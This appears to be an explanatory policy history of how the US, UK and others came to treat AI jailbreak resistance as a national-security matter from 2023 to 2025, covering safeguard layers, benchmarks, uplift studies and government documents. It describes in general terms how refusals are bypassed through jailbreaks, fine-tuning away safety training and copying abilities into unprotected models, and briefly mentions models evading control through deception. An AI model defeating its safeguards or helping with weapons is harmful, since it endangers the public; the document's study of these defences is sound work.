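# How governments came to treat jailbreak resistance as a national-security question, 2023–2025

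## What is a jailbreak, and what makes one a security matter?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text, computer code and scientific explanations on almost any subject. Developers add misuse safeguards, which are technical measures to stop users from getting harmful help from a model, and a jailbreak defeats them. Between 2023 and 2025 several governments came to see jailbreaks as a national-security matter, because the safeguards had become one of the barriers between a hostile user and expert help with a cyberattack or with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

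Much of the evidence comes from three public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most advanced models and their safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) worked inside NIST until the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced it in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. A company that hires virologists still cannot easily consult classified assessments of who is trying to build which weapons.

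Early complaints about jailbreaks concerned offensive or embarrassing output. Users coaxed chatbots into slurs or abuse, screenshots circulated, and the developer looked careless. The glossary of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, still lists discriminatory outputs alongside misuse among the flaws that red-teaming (structured testing in which people play the attacker) should find. A different concern emerged in 2023, when a US executive order singled out models that could help non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could power offensive cyber operations. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute focused its misuse work on chemistry, biology and cyber offence, where it thought the harm could be largest. These harms are much harder to test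 for than offensive output, because help with a pathogen does damage only if it is correct and somebody can act on it, while an insult does damage as soon as somebody reads it.

### How developers train a chatbot to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge of virology and programming, but does not teach it to withhold any of it. Developers teach the model to refuse requests in a later stage. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. If the raters mark down answers that assist a crime and mark up refusals, the model learns to decline such requests. Developers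 then add adversarial training, in which they construct their own attacks and train the model to refuse those as well.

Safety training teaches a model to decline requests but does not remove the underlying knowledge. An early analysis, *Jailbroken* (2023), traced the failures of such training to a conflict between helpfulness and safety, and to safety training that covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training does. Adversarial training reduces these failures but does not eliminate them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they spend much of their time catching up with the latest attack. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data. This limits the capability itself but can make the model less useful, because the coding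 skill that would help an intruder is the same skill that paying customers want.

Refusal training fails some of the time, so developers add other layers of protection. One is monitoring, in which separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, check the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. NIST suggests doing this in tiers, with automated scanning first and human review of what it flags. Another layer is account enforcement, in which the company looks for users who persistently seek harmful help and bans them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups these measures under broader headings: system safeguards limit what a person with access can get out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new jailbreaks appear.

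Engineers call this arrangement defence-in-depth, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up. The extra layers have drawbacks, since filters use computing power and bans can shut out researchers who probe a model to improve it.

### What a jailbreak does to the safeguards

NIST separates unauthorised access, in which an intruder breaks into a system or steals the model, from unauthorised use, in which a person misuses access that the developer legitimately granted. Jailbreaking, unlike hacking in the ordinary sense, is a form of unauthorised use, because the attacker works through the same interface as every other customer.

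*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaking research, gives a harmless example. A chatbot trained to refuse help with illegal acts should decline to explain how to cut down a stop sign, but it gives the advice when the request is worded in a certain way. The refusal training has failed, but the other layers may still work. A classifier reading the output could block the answer, and account enforcement could remove the user, though probably after the user had read the answer.

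Wording that gets a model to answer one harmful request may fail on the next, which limits its value to anyone with many questions. Testers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of testing published in December 2025, counts a universal jailbreak as strong only if the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak that got past every refusal but returned muddled answers would be of little use to someone planning an attack.

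### Capability, safeguard and harm

Official documents and public debate about jailbreaks often conflate three questions. Does the model have a dangerous capability, meaning that without safeguards it could give correct and useful help with a weapon or an intrusion? Do its safeguards keep users from getting that help? Could an attacker use the model's answer to cause harm?

Capability, safeguards and harm each need a different kind of test. To test capability, UK AISI gives models questions and tasks in biology, chemistry and computer security and compares the results with those of human experts. To test safeguards, its red-teamers attack the protected system and record how long they take to get through. Harm is the hardest of the three to study because nobody can responsibly carry out the whole attack. NIST describes public-safety harms as the end of a chain of tasks, and a model can help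 with only some of them. The rest may need laboratories, materials, a means of distribution and people who know how to use them.

The compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, is the figure that most often blurs these questions. It is evidence only about the safeguards. UK AI Security Institute researchers warn that their own compliance results do not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

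A recent benchmark shows how much can hide inside such a number. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful prompts to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They define a "resilience gap" as

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack),

where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate a fixed safety standard. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Yet three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. This may be real robustness. It may also be that those models failed to understand the rewritten prompts, in which case the good score reflects a weakness in capability. Maple and colleagues accordingly want safety scores read beside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe."

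Suppose somebody asks four models for help producing a dangerous pathogen. The models differ in whether they have the relevant knowledge and whether a jailbreak works on them.

| | Safeguards hold | Jailbreak succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lacks the capability** | The refusal costs the attacker nothing | The attacker gets a wrong or useless answer, and the developer may be embarrassed |
| **Model has the capability** | The help stays out of reach for as long as the safeguards hold | The attacker gets expert help |

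Only the bottom right-hand cell, a successful jailbreak of the more capable model, is a security matter. A jailbreak of the less capable model breaks the developer's rules just as much, and both failures would count the same in a compliance rate.

Models have moved between rows as they became more capable. On UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, models scored below PhD-level experts in 2022, passed them at the start of 2024 and were up to 60% above them by 2025, so a jailbreak of the same quality unlocked much more in 2025 than in 2022. Developers also do not always know which row a model is in. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards as a precaution because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon.

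More capable models can do more harm when jailbroken, but they do not seem to be harder to jailbreak. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). GPQA measures general scientific ability, not weapons knowledge, so the result does not settle whether the same is true for biology. It fits the institute's wider observation that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

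### Uplift and marginal risk

A successful jailbreak of a capable model still leaves the third question open. Researchers approach it by measuring uplift, which is how much access to a model improves a person's performance at a task. In one study that UK AI Security Institute staff describe, people without expertise tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some using advanced AI models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, a ratio of 4.7 would mean that roughly one in three succeeded with AI.

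The effect is substantial, and the interval lies well clear of 1. But the participants in this study produced a written plan, which is an early link in NIST's chain. The institute adds that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That is closer to real harm than a written plan, but still some distance from a weapon.

The study's comparison with the internet makes it informative about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Explaining how to take down a stop sign adds about zero marginal risk, because the task requires a saw but no advice. NIST confines its guidance to marginal risk and tells developers to account for the tools attackers already have. It also acknowledges that existing protections, such as controls on physical materials, may affect real-world outcomes much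 more than the model's behaviour does.

Marginal risk is seldom assessed in full. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of openly released models. An analyst first specifies the threat, then describes the risk and defences that exist without such models, gives evidence of the risk the models add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found existing research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk in areas including bioweapons and cyberattacks, which did not mean that the risk was small. They also found that studies which seemed to disagree had often completed different parts of the analysis under different assumptions. They reached these conclusions in early 2024, before the biology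 results described above.

How much a jailbroken expert-level model adds depends largely on the baseline. It may add a lot to what someone could do with a search engine, but it adds very little if anybody can already use an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Open-weight models

The second baseline applies in practice because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of open-weight models. The layers described earlier depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once the weights are public, a user can switch off the monitoring, and the developer has no account to ban. Refusal training remains in the weights, but basic techniques can remove it cheaply, according to UK AI Security Institute testers, so someone with the weights may not need a jailbreak.

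The developer of an open-weight model also cannot repair a weakness in copies already released. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for every user at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only where others choose to adopt it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes. UK AISI, drawing on outside data, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the gap at several months. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore withhold a capability for less than a year before an open model with a comparable one is free to download.

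Governments have been reluctant to give up the benefits of openness, which include independent safety research and more widely shared control over the technology. Attention has therefore turned to filtering training data, the one safeguard that might survive release, because a user cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. However, a user may be able to add that knowledge through fine-tuning, the further training that anyone holding the weights can carry out. The UK AI Security Institute assessed filtering in open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

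## How did the 2023 US executive order treat safeguards?

On 21 July 2023, before the executive order, the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI risk, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) reported. Eight more companies made commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

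Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would red-team major new models, using both their own staff and outside experts. Testers would look at how a model might lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons, but the document did not list nuclear weapons. They would also look at whether a model could help somebody find a software vulnerability, exploit it or use it in an operation, bearing in mind that defenders could use the same skills.

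Some of the promises bear on jailbreaks, though the text never uses the word. The companies promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about "attempts to circumvent safeguards". They also promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, and to publish results of adversarial testing for significant new releases. No company promised that its model would withstand any particular attack, or that it would hold back a model that failed a test. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the chatbots that people were jailbreaking that summer.

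Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the emphasis on outside testing. He wrote in CNAS (2023) that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of such systems' dangerous capabilities.

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023, when he signed *Executive Order 14110*. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. This order's reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president, among other things, demand information from industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

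### Which models the order covered

The order's central category is the "dual-use foundation model", defined in section 3(k). Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

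Section 3(k) gives three examples of dangerous capabilities. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control through deception. Jailbreaks matter mainly for the first two, where a hostile user has to get the model to help. Training a model to refuse users' requests does little to prevent it from deceiving its operators.

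The definition's last sentence covers models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to stop those users from exploiting the dangerous capability. Refusal training, classifiers and account bans therefore never take a model out of the category. Of the three questions about capability, safeguards and harm, only the one about capability determines whether a model belongs. The order never uses the word "jailbreak", but the sentence on safeguards makes most sense if its drafters expected them to fail at least some of the time.

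Filtering the training data is the one protection that could take a model outside the order's definition, because the model would never learn the dangerous material. The definition would still cover the model if someone could easily restore that knowledge by fine-tuning.

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the think tank CNAS, gave a reason for this approach in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated version of the order. He wrote that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, while modifying a trained one may cost only a few hundred. Refusal training offers little protection against such modification because it "can be easily trained away".

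Scharre was commenting on the words "could be easily modified", which cover a different case from the closing sentence. Retraining a model requires its weights, or at least access to a fine-tuning service from the developer, while a jailbreak requires only ordinary access and leaves the model unmodified. Without the closing sentence, a company that kept its weights secret could have argued that its customers had no way to modify the model, and that the product they received refused to help with weapons.

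Ignoring safeguards also keeps the category stable. A safeguard can weaken overnight when somebody finds a new jailbreak, then recover when the developer fixes the flaw. If membership had depended on safeguards, a model could have moved in and out of the category several times a year without any change in its underlying capabilities.

The definition is nevertheless very broad. Its three dangers are only examples, and it sets no measure for "high levels of performance" or for how easy a modification has to be. It also does not specify the baseline for "substantially lowering the barrier", and any judgement of marginal risk depends on that baseline. Scharre himself called the three dangers "somewhat speculative", since existing models had shown only early signs of the relevant abilities. A developer could also complain that good safeguards made no difference to its model's classification, because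 a careless rival's equally capable model fell into the same category. How much these objections matter depends on what the order required of companies with models in that category, which was mainly paperwork.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. The companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected that training from sophisticated threats. They also had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were secured. Clause 4.2(a)(i)(C) required them to report the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to make the model safer, including any "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests".

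That last phrase brought misuse safeguards under the reporting duty. A company had to describe any it used, but the order did not require safeguards or set a level of performance for them.

The tests were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, whose work on misuse came later. Until then, an interim list applied. Companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on whether a model

- lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
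- could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- could replicate or spread itself.

The interim list is narrower than the definition, which names chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It also covers only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biological tests had no biological results to send.

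Scharre pointed out a larger gap in the order, which did not say what would happen if officials read a company's report and judged its safety measures inadequate. Companies did not need the government's approval to release a model.

### A capable model that refuses every weapons question

To see how these clauses fit together, suppose a company trains a general model with 200 billion parameters, using enough computing power to trigger the reporting duty. Before the company adds safeguards, its testers find that the model can guide a non-expert through much of the work of making a biological weapon. The company then adds refusal training and classifiers, and in the next round of tests the model refuses all 1,000 weapons questions. A rival trains an equally capable model and plans to release it without safeguards.

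| Under the order | Model that refuses every weapons question | Equally capable model with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a dual-use foundation model? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company report its red-team results? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it report about mitigations? | Refusal training and classifiers | It has none to describe |
| Does the company need approval to release it? | No | No |

A company that tests a model both with and without its safeguards has to report both sets of results. Officials could then see whether the model is dangerous and whether its safeguards have held so far. If the company tested only the finished product, its report could show that the model refused every harmful request without revealing what it could do with the safeguards removed. The order did not specify which version to test, even though its definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what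 the model can do without safeguards.

If somebody found a universal jailbreak for the careful company's model a month after release, the two models would become much alike to an attacker. The jailbroken model's legal position would not change, because it was in the category from the start. The company must report on an ongoing basis, so it would have to include the jailbreak if its own red team had found it. It is less clear whether the company would have to report a jailbreak that an outsider had posted online, since the clause concerns red-team testing.

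### The computing thresholds

The reporting duty covered planned models, whose capabilities could not yet be tested, as well as finished ones, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a trigger. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

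Tim Fist, also at CNAS, thought the lower threshold was sensible because narrow biological models offered a fairly clear way to cause serious harm in the near term. However, the threshold could cover models that the definition in section 3(k) excludes, because a model trained almost entirely on biological sequences may have neither the broad data nor the wide range of uses that the definition requires.

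According to Scharre, officials set the threshold at 10^26 operations to capture future systems but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre estimated that the computation used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 23 months.

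The usual criticism was that any fixed number will soon be out of date in a field growing this fast. Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS fellow, warned of this in general terms but conceded that regulating by principle instead brings ambiguity. The order addressed the problem by having the Secretary of Commerce update the conditions regularly. When the Commerce Department consulted on its reporting rule, Omaar (2024) also objected to the use of computing thresholds, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

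A more basic difficulty is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. The special threshold for biology reflects this, since it implies that a model could be worrying after a thousandth of the computation. The reporting duty also doesn't depend on safeguards. A company would have to report a harmless model above the threshold but not a more dangerous one just below it, whether or not that model refused any requests.

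The order had a separate threshold for computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines on which companies train models. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast connections. Fist estimated that this meant about 50,000 of the best chips of the time. Such a cluster, running at a typical 30% of its capacity, would reach the model threshold in about 40 days:

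10^20 × 0.30 × 40 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.04 × 10^26.

Fist noted that a developer could train an equally powerful model on a smaller cluster by taking longer. This would not help an American company avoid reporting its model, since the total number of operations would be the same. But a foreign developer could use a smaller cluster to avoid a related provision, under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, that provision applied only if both the model and the cluster exceeded their thresholds.

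### Guardrails, biology and open weights

The order also gave the government itself work on safeguards. Section 4.1(b) told the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to produce a plan within 270 days for tools and facilities to evaluate AI models, and to carry it out as far as law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether models could generate outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The Secretary also had to "develop model guardrails that reduce such risks". The order did not define guardrails or require companies to adopt the ones the department built.

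Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats, particularly biological weapons. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, after consulting AI companies, academics, outside evaluators and the Energy Department. The Secretary then had to report to the president and recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models concerned, including "requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails". The order thus left binding rules on safeguards as a possibility for officials to consider later. It also required the Secretary of Defense to commission a separate study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

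The same section also required White House science officials to draw up a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy from suppliers who followed it. This measure did not depend on how AI models behaved. Someone who had jailbroken a model and extracted good instructions might still need to order genetic material, and screening could catch the order.

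Section 4.6, on open-weight models, said that publishing the weights could greatly help innovation but could also endanger security, for instance through "the removal of safeguards within the model". Rather than restrict publication, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks, benefits and possible policies, and to report back within 270 days.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

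The Commerce Department began collecting information within the 90 days the order allowed. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would make the reporting regular.

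Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the three subjects in the order, including red-team results and mitigations. BIS added a fourth subject, which was other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. That wording seems broad enough to let officials ask about a jailbreak that an outsider had found. BIS left the biological-sequence models to a separate survey.

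The draft repeated the closing sentence of section 3(k) in its own definitions, so safeguards would still not have removed a model from the category. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The proposed duty would therefore have covered almost none of the chatbots that the public could jailbreak in September 2024.

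The rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, concerns the ability of American industry to support national defence, so BIS mostly justified the rule by the needs of the armed forces and their suppliers. They would want access to advanced models and would need those models to be reliable and resistant to cyberattack. BIS discussed misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors last, arguing that test results would help the government decide whether investments in the defence industrial base were needed to counter dangerous capabilities or to ensure "adequate safeguards". It claimed no power to order a company to improve its safeguards. Companies' answers would also be confidential, so outside researchers could not have used them to compare companies' safeguards.

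### The Homeland Security report on CBRN threats

The Department of Homeland Security announced its CBRN report in a news release on 29 April 2024 (DHS, 2024), but the 24-page document became public only in late June, as MeriTalk reported. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers to entry "for all actors, including malign actors".

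Press accounts suggest that the report raised more concern about future models than about those of the time. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted its warning of "novel risks to the homeland" from attackers better able to plan and carry out CBRN attacks. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that some of the chemical and biological models then available had high failure rates and invented answers, but that the department expected further development to improve their accuracy. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that access to laboratories also remained a hurdle, although remotely operated "cloud labs" might let someone develop weapon components unnoticed.

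Several of the recommendations concerned safeguards, and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the fullest account of them. The department wanted the government to create evaluation standards for language models, with questions or lines of questioning and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". This came closer than anything in the executive order to a pass mark for a model's answers, but FedScoop found it unclear what the recommendation would involve. The department also proposed a standard framework for third parties to red-team models before release and for reporting hazards afterwards, with "safe harbor" arrangements for reporting vulnerabilities. The government would train evaluators and red-teamers on CBRN threats if they passed background checks or held security clearances.

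Other proposals would have limited what a model could learn. The department suggested criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data, such as genetic sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers might use for training. This could have kept a general model out of the dual-use category in section 3(k) by preventing it from gaining the relevant capability, whereas refusal training could not keep a model out of that category.

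Callahan told FedScoop that the leading developers had all made voluntary commitments and wanted to do a good job, but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The report did not bind the developers. A department spokesperson quoted by Defense One said the office would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing federal coordination groups and related work led by the White House.

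## What did the Bletchley Declaration say about misuse?

On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a statement about the risks of the most capable AI models. China, India and the United States all signed it on the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the UK government press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the agreement "a landmark achievement".

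The declaration addresses misuse in its fourth paragraph, where the signatories warned of "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do not act as people intended. They were especially concerned about such risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also about disinformation. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the models' "most significant capabilities". Most of the declaration concerns other subjects, including privacy, bias, help for developing countries and AI's benefits for health and education.

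The phrase "such risks" covers loss of control as well as misuse, so even the words on biotechnology are not only about a hostile user. Like section 3(k) of the US order, the declaration treats a model's capabilities as the source of danger, but unlike the order, it contains nothing on safeguards. Its scope is wider in one respect, because the "frontier" includes narrow systems with harmful capabilities as well as general-purpose models. It could therefore cover specialised biological tools.

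Later, the declaration says that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The signatories also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse.

### What the declaration left out

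The declaration comes closest to naming a weapon when it mentions "biotechnology". It does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or use the words "jailbreak", "safeguard" or "national security". It also does not specify what developers should test. A company could therefore claim to have met its responsibility if it measured whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen but never checked whether users could get past its refusals, or if it did the reverse. The declaration sets no standard for safeguards and imposes no legal duty. The countries "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", but they set no penalties and gave nobody the job of checking on the companies.

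Differences between the signatories' laws probably explain much of this. The United States had just imposed a reporting duty under a defence statute, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and China had its own governance framework. A common duty would have required at least one of them to change course. The declaration instead leaves countries to classify risks and make policy according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears twice.

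Weapons would have been even harder to agree on. To decide which capabilities are dangerous, officials have to discuss how someone might build a weapon and where they would get stuck. The United States and China were unlikely to do that together in a public document. The declaration's phrase "cybersecurity and biotechnology" identifies the areas of concern without requiring anyone to reveal what they know.

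A smaller meeting the next day, without China, produced more pointed language. Ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers and agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, refers to national security four times. It provides for tests before and after release, and for governments to work with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China's absence cannot fully account for the change in wording, because Brazil, India and many other signatories were also absent. Even this group named no weapons, and it described tests for harmful capabilities rather than for resistance to jailbreaks.

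### The papers the British government wrote for the summit

Officials had already written about jailbreaks in much more detail. The UK government published a three-part report on AI risks before the summit. One part drew on intelligence assessments and warned that generative AI would make hostile actors more capable, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Another part was *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published on 25 October that covered the state of the technology, its likely progress and its risks.

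According to the discussion paper, the safeguards meant to stop models from complying with harmful requests "are not robust", and users had bypassed them, often by simple means. Models that process images might be especially vulnerable, and methods for generating attacks automatically could worsen the problem. Researchers had published thousands of papers on making AI systems robust, but had not solved the problem for any kind of machine-learning model.

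On cyberattacks, the UK government wrote that people "frequently circumvented" the measures meant to stop models from helping criminals. It added that current models gave criminals limited help because the models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers, but it expected that help to grow as models improved. The declaration does not distinguish between capability and safeguards in this way.

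The paper was more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. Models had some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments, and could provide instructions that somebody might exploit. But it was unclear whether they added anything to what a person could do with a web search, since existing studies had not controlled for that, and experts disagreed about the size of the marginal risk. The paper discussed jailbreaks in relation to safeguards in general and to cybercrime, but not in its passage on these weapons.

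It also described a way to get around a model's safeguards without jailbreaking it. Developers had trained Alpaca, an openly released model, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca did not have the same safety features. Some of a model's abilities can therefore be copied into a less protected model even if the company keeps the original's weights secret.

The discussion paper did not represent government policy. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) followed on 27 October and listed nine kinds of safety practice. It did not represent government policy either. Officials described it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said they were not mandating any particular combination.

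The menu nevertheless contained the summit's clearest statement of why jailbreaks might matter to policy. The UK government observed that users still managed to jailbreak language models even though developers kept patching them. If such weaknesses persisted and models became dangerous enough, it said, "significant restrictions on model use may be warranted".

Much of the practical advice followed from the expectation that safeguards would sometimes fail:

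- Outside evaluators should, where possible, receive versions of a model without its safety measures, to see what users might obtain through a jailbreak. They should also be able to test the components of the deployed system, including its filters.
- Developers should include known jailbreak attempts in the data they use to build filters.
- If a filter blocks the same user several times in quick succession, the developer should consider a warning, tighter limits or a ban. Identity checks could keep banned users from simply opening new accounts.
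- Companies should be ready to withdraw a model or return to an earlier version in cases of extreme or persistent misuse.

The advice on evaluators called for tests both with and without safeguards, a point the US order had left open. The British document also asked companies to evaluate whether models could assist with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Neither this list nor the White House commitments of July 2023 included nuclear weapons.

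Officials had doubts about treating jailbreaks like ordinary software bugs. A security researcher who finds a bug often tells the company first and the public later, which gives the company a reason to fix it. But it may be unclear how to fix a weakness in an AI model. The document suggested that publishing a weakness might not be justified if fixing it would take very long or was impossible. Restricting publication would make it harder for customers and rival developers to learn how well a safeguard worked, though the government proposed sharing general lessons.

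The menu also included thresholds. A company would decide in advance what level of risk it would not accept, commit to specific protections, and prepare to pause development or release if it reached the threshold without those protections in place. Officials admitted that evaluation science was too new for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably. They recommended setting thresholds conservatively, so that companies would act before reaching the most dangerous level.

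### The session on misuse

Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the summit's first roundtable, which was about misuse. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with the chairs, participants considered GPT-4 and similar models, which made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The participants expected the risk to grow as models became more accurate and more widely available.

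The roundtable's "slightly easier" is compatible with the declaration's much stronger "catastrophic", because the roundtable was estimating what existing models added, while the declaration was about the technology's potential.

The summary says little about safeguards. It states that companies had "started to put some safeguards around their models", that governments needed to complement this, especially through testing, and that understanding of how to develop adequate safeguards was still at an early stage. It does not mention users getting past existing safeguards, although the host government had described this a week earlier.

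Elsewhere at the summit, participants raised stricter ideas. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that developers might in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and that governments could set standards for how often a model may "fail or surprise", measured in a reproducible way. Such a standard could have been extended to safeguards by setting a maximum rate at which jailbreaks could succeed. The participants left these ideas for later summits, but they agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, which the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead.

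### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Critics objected to the summit's priorities. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the event had caused controversy by pushing long-term risks to the front of the debate. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, said in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* that disinformation was "more pressing than speculation about existential risk", though he was pleased that the declaration had addressed it.

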